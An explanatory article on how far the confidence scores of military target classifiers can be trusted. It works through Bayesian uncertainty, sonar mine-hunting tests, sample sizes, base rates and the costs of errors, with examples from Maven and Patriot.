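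A Bayesian neural network gets a similar spread from a single network. Each weight has a range of plausible values, some more probable than others, rather than the one fixed value it would have in an ordinary network. To score an image, the software draws a value for every weight, runs the image through the network, then repeats this with fresh draws and averages the results. Developers can't calculate the right ranges exactly for a large network, so they pick a simple family of distributions and search for the member that comes closest. The quality of the uncertainty estimate depends on how good that approximation is.

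*Classification of Imaging Artifacts in Synthetic Aperture Sonar With Bayesian Deep Learning* (Orescanin, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compares two common versions. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run. This adds no weights, and it lengthened training by less than 10 percent. Flipout gives each weight an average and a spread, and varies the weights differently for every image in a batch. This doubles the number of values the network has to learn, and roughly doubled the training time.

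### A poor picture or an unfamiliar object

Two contacts can both have an average score of 0.5 for different reasons. One scores 0.5 on every run because its echo is so faint that a mine and a rock would look alike, which is data uncertainty. The other scores 0.95 on half the runs and 0.05 on the other half. This is model uncertainty, in which each set of weights produces a clear answer but the training images were not enough to determine which set is right.

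Developers can separate the two with entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread over the classes. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ) / log *n*

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the scores for the *n* classes. The entropy of the averaged scores is 1, the maximum, for both contacts. But if the software calculates the entropy of each run and then averages the results, it gets 1 for the faint echo and 0.29 for the contact with conflicting runs. This average is the data uncertainty. Subtracting it from the entropy of the averaged scores gives the model uncertainty, which is 0 for the faint echo and 0.71 for the other contact.

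The distinction affects what people should do next. If the echo is faint, the remedy is a better picture, perhaps from another angle, and training on more images of the same quality would not help. If the runs conflict, the remedy is new training examples or a person's judgment. *Uncertainty quantification with deep learning through variational inference* (Orescanin, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction for sonar images and argues that it matters for interpreting a classifier's results.

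An unfamiliar object can get a high score with little sign of uncertainty. A network learns boundaries between the classes in its training data, and its score generally rises as an image gets further from the boundary. A lobster pot may fall far on the mine side just because it is so unlike the rocks in the training set, and softmax has no "neither" class unless developers add one. A Bayesian network gives a warning only if its runs produce different results. If every run treats a shadow of a certain length as a mine, they will all classify a lobster pot with that shadow as a mine, and there will be no warning.

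Radar research provides some evidence that Bayesian networks help with unfamiliar data. In a 2021 master's dissertation from the University of Pretoria, *Improved explainability through uncertainty estimation in automatic target recognition of SAR images*, an ordinary network gave overconfident scores on data unlike the training set, while a similar Bayesian network indicated low confidence. The Bayesian network was less accurate, however, classifying 93.1 percent of targets correctly compared with 96.8 percent for the ordinary one. When its uncertainty was mapped over whole radar scenes, it was highest near large groups of trees and near shadows. Retraining on the wrong answers that had high uncertainty reduced the overall uncertainty but also reduced detection performance, so lower uncertainty does not prove that a classifier has improved.

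*An informative confidence metric for ATR*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argues that every target a radar classifier declares should come with an estimate of reliability, and that researchers had mostly neglected this. It also shows that classifiers that seem similar may differ fundamentally in whether they can identify any target with high confidence, a difference that accuracy figures don't reveal.

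A Gaussian process accounts for unfamiliarity more directly. It compares a new image with the training examples and relies most on the similar ones. If none are similar, the prediction returns to its starting assumption, with a wide margin of uncertainty. *Star-Galaxy Image Separation with Computationally Efficient Gaussian Process Classification* (2021) uses that margin to decide when not to classify an image. The method calculates a number that is above zero for one class and below zero for the other. If the margin around the number includes zero, the software labels the image "ambiguous" and leaves it for manual review or further imaging. A wider margin means more ambiguous images and fewer errors among the rest.

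Mine-hunting researchers have tried a similar approach. In *Mine-Like Object Sensing in Sonar Imagery with a Compact Deep Learning Architecture*, Phung, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) combined a neural network with a Gaussian process. Their stated aim was to provide well-calibrated uncertainty. Because real images were scarce, they used a second network to generate more for training. Their classifier correctly classified 81.6 percent of 349 sonar snapshots, significantly more than earlier methods.

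That result concerns accuracy, and 349 images is a small sample for checking calibration. Divided evenly among ten bands of scores, it would give about 35 images per band. The Gaussian process also can't recover information that the neural network discards. If the network reduces a lobster pot and a mine to nearly the same features, the Gaussian process will treat them as similar, and its margin of uncertainty will be narrow.

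### Leaving the doubtful cases to a person

If uncertainty is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, the software can abstain on the most uncertain contacts and hand them to an operator. An abstention curve plots the classifier's performance on the remaining contacts as it abstains on more. Orescanin, Olson and colleagues plotted such curves for sonar, although their networks detected faults in the image, not mines.

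The researchers began with 28 synthetic aperture sonar images from four areas in Norwegian waters and one off Italy. All but one were of good quality. They then reprocessed the raw data with deliberate faults. In one version they set the speed of sound wrong by 40 metres a second, which blurs the image. In another they set the vehicle's heading wrong by about a third of a degree, which produces ghost copies of bright objects. In the third they added noise. The network had to classify each image as having one of these three faults or none.

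The team set aside three whole images and cut the other 25 into patches six metres square. They trained the network on about 84,000 overlapping patches from parts of each image. Separate parts of the same images provided about 5,000 patches for tuning and another 5,000 for choosing between models. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the network's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds. A score of 1 means both are perfect.

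An ordinary network had an F1 score of 0.88 on the patches used to choose between models. Flipout reached 0.92, and discarding the 20 percent of patches with the highest entropy raised that to 0.98. Monte Carlo dropout did worse than the ordinary network, with an accuracy of 87 percent, and reached 0.98 only after nearly 40 percent of the patches were discarded.

Because the four classes were equally common, F1 is close to accuracy, and flipout's score corresponds to about 80 errors per 1,000 patches. After it abstained on 200 of them, about 16 errors remained among the other 800, so the discarded patches contained about 64 errors and 136 correct answers. If an operator had to review the discarded patches, about two in three of those reviews would have been unnecessary.

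In the 2023 paper, rejecting the most uncertain 10 percent of patches raised accuracy from 92 to 96 percent. If its model behaved like the later one, the first 100 patches rejected contained about 44 errors and the next 100 about 20. Each further 100 sends the operator more patches that the network had classified correctly.

Orescanin and colleagues call this result calibrated uncertainty, meaning that performance improves after removing the most uncertain cases. This tests how well a classifier ranks cases by uncertainty, and a badly calibrated classifier can pass it. For example, a classifier might score easy contacts 0.99 and be right 80 percent of the time, and score hard contacts 0.9 and be right 60 percent of the time. Removing the hard contacts raises its accuracy, but both scores are far too high. The researchers also compared log loss, on which flipout did best, but log loss depends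 on both calibration and accuracy.

The improvement from 0.92 to 0.98 is also probably larger than a navy would get on a new seabed. The patches came from the same 25 images as the training data, and the team had used them to choose its model. The very narrow confidence interval for flipout's accuracy, 92.68 to 92.76 percent, doesn't remove this doubt, because the researchers calculated it by repeatedly sampling from 500 runs of the network. It therefore covers the randomness of the weights but not the variation between pieces of seabed.

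The three images the team had set aside were a harder test. The first showed a rocky seabed much like the training images. The network did well on it, and its mistakes tended to fall in a smooth mud channel where the uncertainty was high. The second showed a sandy bottom with trawl marks, which were absent from the training data, and the network labelled the undamaged version as having a heading error. Its uncertainty was high, so abstention could have caught many of these mistakes, but only by rejecting much of an undamaged image. The confusion arises because ghost copies are hard to see where there are no bright objects to copy.

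The last image came from a survey in rough conditions and probably had several real faults at once. Nobody knew for certain which faults it had, so the researchers gave no accuracy for it. In a controlled trial with combined faults, strong noise dominated the network's output whatever other faults were present. The network easily detected sound-speed errors of 40 metres a second even alongside a small heading error, with an F1 score of 0.97, but the score fell to 0.65 for errors of 20 metres a second. The researchers conclude that real surveys need a network that can report several faults together.

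A fault detector of this kind could still help the operator with the half-buried object. If it flags the image as out of focus, the mine classifier's 0.9 is based on poor evidence, and it makes sense to survey the spot again. A clean image doesn't mean the 0.9 is correct, since the study didn't test whether a mine classifier's scores can be believed.

Conformal prediction is a different way to decide when to abstain, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Developers take a set of contacts of known identity that they did not use for training, record the score the classifier gave each contact's true class, and find the cut-off that about 90 percent of those scores reach. For a new contact, the software lists every class whose score reaches the cut-off. If it lists more than one, such as "mine" and "rock", a person decides. If the new contacts come from the same population as the old ones,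 the list will include the true class at least 90 percent of the time on average.

If the software's list of possible classes is guaranteed to include the true class 90% of the time on average, it can still leave out a rare class such as mines. Among 1,000 contacts, 50 of them mines, the list can omit the true class 100 times and still meet the guarantee, and those 100 omissions could include all 50 mines. Setting a separate cut-off for each class solves this problem if the developers have enough verified mines. The guarantee may still fail on a new seabed, because contacts there may not come from the same population as those used to set the cut-offs.

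### What a field test has to include

All these methods need data with known answers, and their results hold only for conditions like those in the data. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, Dudgeon (1998) describes the many conditions that can affect a radar image. A tank can turn its turret, open its hatches, carry fuel drums or sit under a camouflage net. The background varies even more, and it contains other manufactured objects that developers may know too little about to model. Changing the viewing angle by a few degrees alters the grainy pattern in the image. Dudgeon warns that running the software over a large collection of images may reveal little about situations that the collection lacks.

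An official test of Knifefish, an underwater vehicle that the US Navy uses to find mines, ran into this problem. The vehicle's contacts are classified by software after each mission. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, trained Navy operators completed six missions in each of two areas with different conditions, using objects that stood in for foreign mines. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Criticizes Knifefish Testing Environment As Too Limited* reports that the areas resembled those where the developers had trained and tuned the classifier, so the office could not assess how well the vehicle would perform elsewhere.

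A convincing test therefore uses each site for only one purpose. Developers train the classifier on some sites, fit the temperature or the abstention cut-off on others, then freeze the software before testers try it at a new site. If anyone adjusts a threshold after seeing the results, that site has become part of the development data and the testers need another one.

The test sites need realistic clutter, in roughly the amounts that crews encounter. Mines should lie at several angles and burial depths, and some should be left long enough for the seabed to shift and sea life to grow on them. Dudgeon recommends a standard set of problems of increasing difficulty. For mine-hunting, this could begin with exposed mines on flat sand and end with half-buried ones among boulders. Testers should also count any mine that the prescreener drops as missed, because it gets no score and would otherwise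 be left out of the results.

Establishing the truth is often the hardest part of checking a score. In *Experts Fusion and Multilayer Perceptron Based on Belief Learning* (2008), Martin and Osswald point out that when nobody knows the real seabed, the only information comes from human experts, who sometimes contradict one another. Martin and Osswald trained their classifier on labels that kept this uncertainty. For *Evaluation for Uncertain Image Classification and Segmentation* (2008), experts marked the types of seabed on 42 sonar images and recorded whether they were sure, moderately sure or not sure of each one.

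Both papers concern seabed types, but wrong labels distort a calibration test for mines in the same way. Suppose 90 of 100 contacts scored 0.9 really are mines, and the experts mistake one mine in ten for a rock. They will record 81 mines, and a perfectly calibrated classifier will look overconfident by 9 points. Testers can avoid labelling contacts from the same kind of image that the classifier used by planting the targets and sending divers or cameras to the other contacts.

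Testers should then report the results by seabed and burial. The 200 contacts scored 0.9 in the earlier example could consist of 120 on sand, of which 108 were mines, and 80 among rocks, of which 42 were mines. At that score, the classifier would be calibrated on sand, where 90 percent of the contacts were mines, but badly overconfident among rocks, where 53 percent were. Reducing all 200 scores to 0.75 would match the overall share of mines, but the scores would then be too low on sand and still too high among rocks.

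A test result also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. DOT&E's account of fiscal 2025 notes that the Navy is changing how it analyses data after mine-hunting missions, among other improvements. If engineers can update a model in days, as the supplier of Project AMMO claims, somebody has to repeat at least part of the test at the same pace. Navies don't always wait for even the first test to finish. According to DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle*, the US Navy declared its AN/AQS-20C mine-hunting sonar ready for initial use in May 2023 and planned to complete the operational evaluation in the following fiscal year.

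### How many contacts are enough

A supplier may report that its classifier made no errors in 300 trials. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that it makes no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is 0.00994, so a classifier with an error rate just under 1 percent would make no errors in about one such test in 20. At 95 percent confidence, zero errors in 300 trials therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

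If a test produces no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the upper limit on the error rate at 95 percent confidence. Thirty trials without an error support a rate below about 10 percent, and it takes about 3,000 to support a rate below 0.1 percent. One error in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials of the relevant kind. If only 20 of the 300 contacts were mines and the classifier found them all, the test would support a miss rate below about 14 percent. If only five of those 20 were buried in sand, the test would provide almost no evidence about buried mines.

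Contacts from the same site are not independent either, because they share the same water, seabed and sonar settings. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of contacts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of contacts at each site and *r* is the correlation between results at the same site. With 30 contacts at each of ten sites and a correlation of 0.1, 300 contacts provide only as much information as about 77 independent ones. A perfect record would support a claim that the error rate is below about 4 percent. Running the sonar past the same ten mines 30 times would provide even less information.

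Users as well as testers should help decide how low the error rate has to be. The National Academies say in a study of how the US Air Force tests AI that users will judge a system against the performance they had without it. A test of a mine-hunting classifier would therefore need to include experienced operators reviewing the same images without it.

### An Air Force experiment and its retelling

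A well-known account of an overconfident target classifier comes from Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included in a December news digest. The article reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time," although its confidence indicated 90 percent accuracy, and he blamed the training data.

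The 65-point gap is more than four times the one in the mine example, and it fits what one would expect from the mathematics. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, and a correction fitted on the first kind of image could not have allowed for those changes. But the account is weak evidence, because it omits the number of images, how the program calculated its 90 percent figure, and whether 25 percent was the share of missiles the program found or the share of its labels that were right.

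The story has also changed in later coverage. In 2026, Air Force Times wrote that the program had scored roughly 25 percent "in real conditions". Defense One had described an experiment in which the conditions differed from those in training. That result is a good reason to test for such changes, but it does not measure performance in combat.

### Maven's accuracy figures

The same Air Force Times article repeats the most widely quoted accuracy figures for a system in service, the Pentagon's Maven programme. Maven uses software to find objects in drone and satellite images, and its main platform, Maven Smart System, combines those detections with other intelligence. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in bad weather or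 poor visibility.

Air Force Times gives these figures in the present tense, two years after Bloomberg published them. It doesn't mention how many images were used, what the objects were, or whether the analysts and the software worked on the same material. There is no figure for analysts in bad weather, so readers can't tell whether the software fell further behind or people had just as much trouble. The figures also don't measure calibration. A classifier that is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 0.6, and an operator could use it sensibly. The Air Force program was more misleading because it reported 90 percent.

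Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), gives a different figure. Special operations forces in Somalia, among the first users, found the software useless and disconnected it. It later proved helpful at times, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. This figure is the share of detections that were false alarms, so it is not comparable with the 60 percent, and the two together don't show that the software improved.

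More recent accounts mostly describe speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. It also cites an exercise in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. It adds that the system has "by all accounts" improved dramatically since then, but gives no accuracy figure.

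The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's imagery models, has been no more forthcoming. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that everyone wants a report card and cited an 80 percent improvement in processing delay over one year. He called speed the best measure of how the agency's year was going.

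The agency accredits models by evaluating how a programme develops and tests them, according to Whitworth in Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that two models had passed by 2025, one of them from Maven, and that the agency now uses a standard summary sheet for each model. Somebody inside the agency may well have checked the scores during accreditation. Outsiders learn only that a model passed, not how often its detections are right or whether its stated confidence matches that rate.

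The public evidence from the battlefield is mostly anecdotal. In the article Air Force Times carried, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets in the open. His estimate applies to different software, and he gave no counts to support it.

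## Working out what the score means in one place and for one decision

A classifier can pass a fair test on one seabed and still mislead a crew on another because mines are rarer there. To interpret its output, the crew needs the base rate, which is the share of contacts in the area that are mines. The right action then depends on the consequences of each possible mistake.

### One survey in numbers

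Suppose a survey of a channel produces 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are mines. The classifier flags 90 percent of mines and 10 percent of harmless objects:

| | Mines | Harmless objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged contacts, or 8.3 percent, are mines. The flag is still informative, because the chance that a contact was a mine was 1 percent before classification. If a contact isn't flagged, that chance falls to about 0.1 percent.

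If the developers tested the same classifier on 500 mines and 500 harmless objects, it would flag 450 mines and 50 harmless objects, so 90 percent of its flags would be right. A crew that applied the test report's figure in the channel would overestimate the probability that a flagged contact was a mine by a factor of nearly 11, even though the classifier's error rates hadn't changed.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers without a table. It is simplest in terms of odds, the number of mines for each harmless object:

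odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is for a mine than for a harmless object. For a flag it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so a flag multiplies the odds of a mine by 9. In the channel, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1 in 12. In the balanced test, they start at 1 to 1 and rise to 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90 percent.

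The rule can also adjust a score for a new place. A trained classifier's scores have the class shares of its training data built in as a starting assumption, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) explains. To replace that assumption, developers divide the odds in the score by the odds in the training data, then multiply by the local odds. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give this correction for medical classifiers, which developers often deliberately train on more balanced data than doctors see in practice. If the half-buried object's 0.9 was calibrated on data that were half mines, its odds of 9 to 1 become 1 to 11 in the channel, and the corrected probability is again 8.3 percent. The correction can't raise a score of exactly zero, even if the object is a mine, because zero multiplied by any number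 is still zero.

The correction assumes that mines look the same to the sonar in both places, and that harmless objects do too. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) states this assumption for the general case, but it often fails at sea. In *A Bayesian Network Approach to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Modern Mine Hunting*, Hammond, Midtgaard and Connors (2021) mapped estimated sonar performance across a bay off Elba. The chance of detecting a mine was high over smooth sediment, lower in seagrass and low in the surf zone, and false alarms were more likely over finely textured seabed. If seagrass lowered the share of mines our classifier flags to 70 percent and raised the share of clutter it flags to 20 percent, the likelihood ratio would drop from 9 to 3.5. A flagged contact would then be a mine 3.4 percent of the time, even with the base rate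 unchanged.

The base rate was far more lopsided for the US Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in 30 days. Patriot units fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. The board judged that the system's largely automatic procedures were suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to these conditions.

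Suppose such a system recognised every missile and mistook one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms and nine correct ones, so 18 percent of its alarms would be correct. The base rate doesn't fully explain the Patriot incidents, since the board also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly and that batteries lacked information from other units.

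### Taking another look

The crew can send the vehicle back to the 108 flagged contacts. If the second look makes its errors independently of the first, it will flag about 8.1 of the 9 mines and 9.9 of the 99 harmless objects, and a contact flagged twice will be a mine 45 percent of the time. A third independent flag raises this to 88 percent. Each flag multiplies the odds that a contact is a mine by nine, so the odds are 1:11 after the first flag, 9:11 after the second and 81:11 after the third.

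If the second look produces no flag, it divides the odds by nine and the probability returns to 1 percent, where it was before the classifier ran. Requiring three flags in a row also misses mines. Each look misses a tenth of the remaining mines, so only about seven of the original ten would be flagged all three times.

These figures depend on independence. The next table shows what happens to contacts flagged twice if some of the first look's false alarms come back:

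| Second look | Mines flagged twice | Harmless objects flagged twice | Chance of a mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Half of the false alarms repeat | 8.1 | 49.5 | 14% |
| All results repeat | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |

An error repeats if its cause is still there. A rock whose irregular side faces south may look like a mine on every pass from the north. A sonar that shows only the outline of an oil drum will show the same outline tomorrow. Running the same program twice on the same image provides no new evidence, and two programs trained on the same images, like the networks in an ensemble, share any gaps in that training set.

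Changing the angle removes only the first of these causes. Suppose 50 of the 99 false alarms are drums that resemble mines from every side. Even if further sonar passes eliminated the other 49 and kept all nine mines, only nine of the remaining 59 contacts, or 15 percent, would be mines. To tell the mines from the drums, the crew would need another kind of evidence, such as a camera image.

Hammond and colleagues divide the seabed into squares two metres across and calculate how much such evidence can change the probability that a square contains a mine. In their typical simulated case, a sonar contact raises that probability from 0.003 to 21 percent, and visual identification raises it to 93 percent. The crew then lays a small charge on the object and watches the surface. An explosion raises the probability that there was a mine to 99.9 percent, and if there is no explosion, it falls to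 60 percent. The figures depend on assumed error rates, but they show why a crew should also record when an expected event doesn't happen.

Software can help choose the next viewpoint. *A Hybrid Model-Based and Model-Free Framework for Active Multi-View Viewpoint Optimization* (2026) tests a method that searches eight positions around an object for informative angles. The test used sonar images of marine debris on a turntable, so the method did not have to find the same object again at sea. Wilby and Harbaugh (2010), in *Classification Using Multiple Pass Fusion*, say that matching detections from separate passes is harder than matching them within one image. If the software matches a mine in one pass to the rock beside it in another, it will combine evidence about two different objects.

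Developers can also train a classifier on both images together, so it can learn from examples how the two looks are related. In *Multiaspect Classification of Sidescan Sonar Images*, Fawcett, Myers and colleagues (2010) compared this with three ways of combining separate results for each image, using sonar data on rocks and three types of dummy mine. Two of the three did about as well as the joint classifier without training on pairs of images. Those two methods are useful where pairs are scarce, but the comparison doesn't establish that errors on a new seabed would be independent.

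The patent application *Data Fusion on Target Taxonomies* (2022) proposes software that combines detections from several sensors and recognition algorithms. It treats the detections as independent given the object's true class, even when several algorithms have processed the same data. The stated reason is that most of the error comes from each algorithm's imperfect model of its target and little from the shared measurement. That reasoning is weak if the algorithms learned from the same images, because their models may be wrong in the same way. Before multiplying the odds from two results, testers should count how often the second is wrong when the first is wrong.

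### What a mistake would cost

Suppose inspecting a contact carries a loss of 1 and missing a mine a loss of 100, and that inspection always identifies the object correctly. If a contact has probability *p* of being a mine, leaving it uninspected has an expected loss of 100*p*. Inspection is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 1, so the threshold is 1 percent. The probability is 8.3 percent for a flagged contact, well above the threshold, and 0.1 percent for an unflagged one, well below it.

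Inspecting all 1,000 contacts would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and so would inspecting none and missing all ten mines. Inspecting only the 108 flagged contacts means a loss of 208 units, 108 for the inspections and 100 for the one missed mine. If a missed mine counts as 1,000 units instead, the loss from that policy rises to 1,108, and the crew should inspect everything. The classifier could then help only with the order of inspection.

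Accuracy is a misleading measure here because it counts both kinds of error equally. Our classifier labels 900 of the 1,000 contacts correctly. Software that never flagged anything would label 990 correctly but find no mines. Flores and colleagues criticise accuracy for this reason and argue that evaluations should explicitly account for how serious each kind of error is relative to the other.

To say that a missed mine is 100 times as bad as an inspection is to weigh the possible loss of a ship and its crew against a diver's time and danger. People can reasonably disagree about that ratio, and sonar data can't settle it. A developer who builds a threshold into the classifier has chosen a ratio for the navy, perhaps without noticing. A named commander should set the ratio and record the reasons, so that others can challenge that judgment separately from the classifier.

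The crew also gives up more to make each inspection when its workload is heavy. Marine Technology News' *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges* quotes Commander Herman Lammers, director of NATO's mine warfare centre in Ostend, on the extra time that proper classification needs as the number of detected objects grows. If the crew has time for only 50 inspections, each one takes the place of another, and the crew can no longer use the 1 percent threshold to decide where to go first. It should begin with the contacts most likely to be mines, or with those nearest the shipping lane.

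An attack needs a different calculation. For any action, compare the harm of taking it wrongly with the harm of wrongly holding back:

threshold = harm of acting wrongly / (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly holding back)

Each harm is the extra loss compared with making the right choice. An unnecessary inspection wastes 1 unit, and skipping a necessary one loses 99 (the mine's 100 minus 1 for the inspection), so the threshold is again 1 percent. Suppose instead that the object is a small boat with people on board, and that destroying a harmless boat would be 20 times as bad as sparing a hostile one. The probability that the boat is hostile would then have to exceed 20/21, or about 95 percent, to pass the threshold for attack. At 8.3 percent, 11 of every 12 attacks would destroy harmless boats, and even three independent flags would only bring the probability to 88 percent. Passing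 the threshold would not in itself make an attack lawful, because the law sets its own conditions.

*Data Fusion on Target Taxonomies* blurs this difference. The user states a desired confidence level. If the combined result falls below that level, the system can send sensors to collect more data. One of the patent's claims adds that if the result is above it, the object can be targeted with a munition. A user who chose 60 percent because it seemed high enough to end a search would then also have set the threshold for using a weapon.

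### Estimating the base rate

In a real channel, nobody knows how many mines there are. Hammond and colleagues first set a maximum of 128 mines for an area two kilometres by one, assuming that each blast reaches 60 metres and that an enemy wouldn't waste mines by letting their blast areas overlap. Their software then tries values from zero up to that maximum and gives more weight to those that best explain what the survey found. The method estimated the number of mines better than three alternatives in 27 of 40 simulated minefields. However, the same model generated and analysed the minefields, so the test could not show whether the model's assumptions were wrong.

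Older methods often begin by treating every possible number of mines as equally likely. Bryan and Carthel (2006) do so in *A Bayesian approach to predicting an unknown number of targets* to obtain a simple formula. If a search finds each mine with probability *p* and has found *m* of them, the expected number remaining is (*m* + 1)(1 − *p*)/*p*. For a search that has found no mines, the formula gives about 0.1 remaining when *p* is 0.9 and nine when *p* is 0.1, whether or not anyone had reason to suspect mines before the search.

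In *The Number of Mines is Less Than Infinity*, Rosenthal, a statistician at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, objects to this default starting point. He calculates that it is practically equivalent to expecting a quadrillion mines, enough to cover the world's oceans at intervals of about 0.6 metres. He would instead ask mine-warfare staff how many mines there could be and how sure they are. They could be fairly sure if they had watched a vessel with room for ten mines laying them, but much less so if they had only asked themselves "if I were a minelayer, what would I do?" After the search, a statistical test would compare the staff's estimate with the default. If the estimate fitted the results badly, the software would warn the commander, who could reject the estimate and return to the default.

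Rosenthal's proposal is sensible because there is usually too little search data to correct a bad guess. For the same reason, though, his test may miss a moderate error. A staff that expects five mines when there are 15 could easily get search results that fit both numbers.

The share of contacts the classifier flags gives some information about the base rate. Our classifier flagged 10.8 percent. With no mines it would have flagged 10 percent, and each percentage point of mines adds 0.8 of a point to that figure, so the base rate appears to be 1 percent. But if the false-alarm rate in this channel is 9 percent, the same 108 flags imply a base rate of 2.2 percent, and if it is 11 percent, they imply a negative number of mines. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses this kind of estimation and notes that overconfident scores need calibration first. When targets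 are rare, the estimate also requires a very precise false-alarm rate.

A single base rate for a whole channel can also hide dangerous patches. On land, *RestoreAI* (2025) uses the pattern of mines already found, such as a line, to predict the risk nearby. A crew that has found three mines in a line across a channel has good reason to raise the base rate along that line but not elsewhere.

The enemy can also change the base rate by laying dummy mines, such as the empty barrels that the National Academies mention. If it added 100 of these to our channel and the classifier flagged 90 of them, nine of the 198 flagged contacts would be real mines. The probability that a flagged contact is a mine would fall from 8.3 to 4.5 percent, even though the number of real mines had not changed.

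### Who may change it

Raising the base rate from 1 to 10 percent raises the probability for a flagged contact from 8.3 to 50 percent, even with no new sonar data. Anyone who can edit the base rate can therefore change what every flag means. It makes sense for intelligence staff to propose the figure, for the commander to approve it, and for the system to record the old and new values and the evidence. An operator who sees something unexpected should be able to request a change quickly but not make one unnoticed.

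A rough estimate of the base rate is enough for some decisions. With the costs assumed earlier, the crew should inspect flagged contacts and leave the others alone at any base rate between about 0.1 and 8.3 percent. Staff who disagree over whether it is 1 or 3 percent can therefore send a diver without resolving the disagreement, though they would have to resolve it before relying on the probability for an attack.

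Counting the same evidence twice is harder to spot. Suppose an informant reports minelaying, and staff raise the base rate from 1 to 10 percent because of that report. A flagged contact now has a 50 percent probability of being a mine. If the software has also used the report in classifying the contact, and gives it the same weight, the probability rises to 92 percent. A sonar classifier that uses only images avoids this error, but target-nomination software may combine the images with intelligence reports. If the informant was lying, both the base rate and the classification will be wrong, and they will appear to confirm each other.

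Feedback from inspections can cause the same error. *Data Fusion on Target Taxonomies* proposes starting with expert estimates or counts of objects in the region, then updating the counts as people in the field confirm what the system detected. If our crew inspects only flagged contacts, it will find nine mines in 108 inspections. That rate, 8.3 percent, already includes the effect of the flag. If someone enters it as the new base rate, multiplying the odds by nine again will count the flag twice and give 45 percent. To measure the base rate, the crew must also inspect a random sample of unflagged contacts.

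### "59 percent likely hostile"

In *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a War on the Rocks essay, the US military pilot Daniel Eichler and the data engineer Ronald Thompson imagine a soldier whose small drone finds three men a kilometre away. Software estimates a 59 percent chance that they are hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. It offers to investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft or coordinate a strike. Eichler and Thompson want soldiers to learn to treat such a figure as a probability, and they propose placing specialists in units to explain the software.

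The advice is good, but their explanation of the number makes an important mistake. They write that the group "will be deemed hostile" 59 times out of 100, but if the software is calibrated, 59 of 100 such groups *are* hostile. Suppose analysts labelled 59 of 100 training groups hostile, but 20 of those were farmers carrying tools. Software that reproduced the labels would report 59 percent when the true share was 39. If troops then recorded everyone they attacked as hostile, later data would appear to confirm the mistake.

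Even if the 59 percent is accurate, it is a much stronger reason for some of the three options on the screen than for others. Another look has little downside and could prevent an ambush. Striking 100 such groups of three men would mean attacking 41 groups, or 123 men, who were not hostile.

The soldier also needs to know what the score already reflects. If half the groups in the software's training data were hostile, a score of 59 percent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.44. In a valley where 2 percent of groups are hostile, the corrected probability would be 2.9 percent. But location is one of the software's inputs, so the score may already reflect the valley's low rate of hostile groups, and correcting for it again would then be a mistake. The essay suggests that the soldier might recognise how local fighters dress, but appearance is also an input, so the score may already reflect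 that too.

Any case belongs to many possible classes, each with its own frequency, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to use. This is called the reference-class problem. Suppose the software gave 59 percent to 1,000 groups and 590 were hostile, so it was calibrated overall. Perhaps 600 of those groups were moving at night, and 510 of them were hostile, while the other 400 were crossing farmland by day, and 80 of them were hostile. For three men in a field at noon, 20 percent would then be a better estimate than 59 percent.

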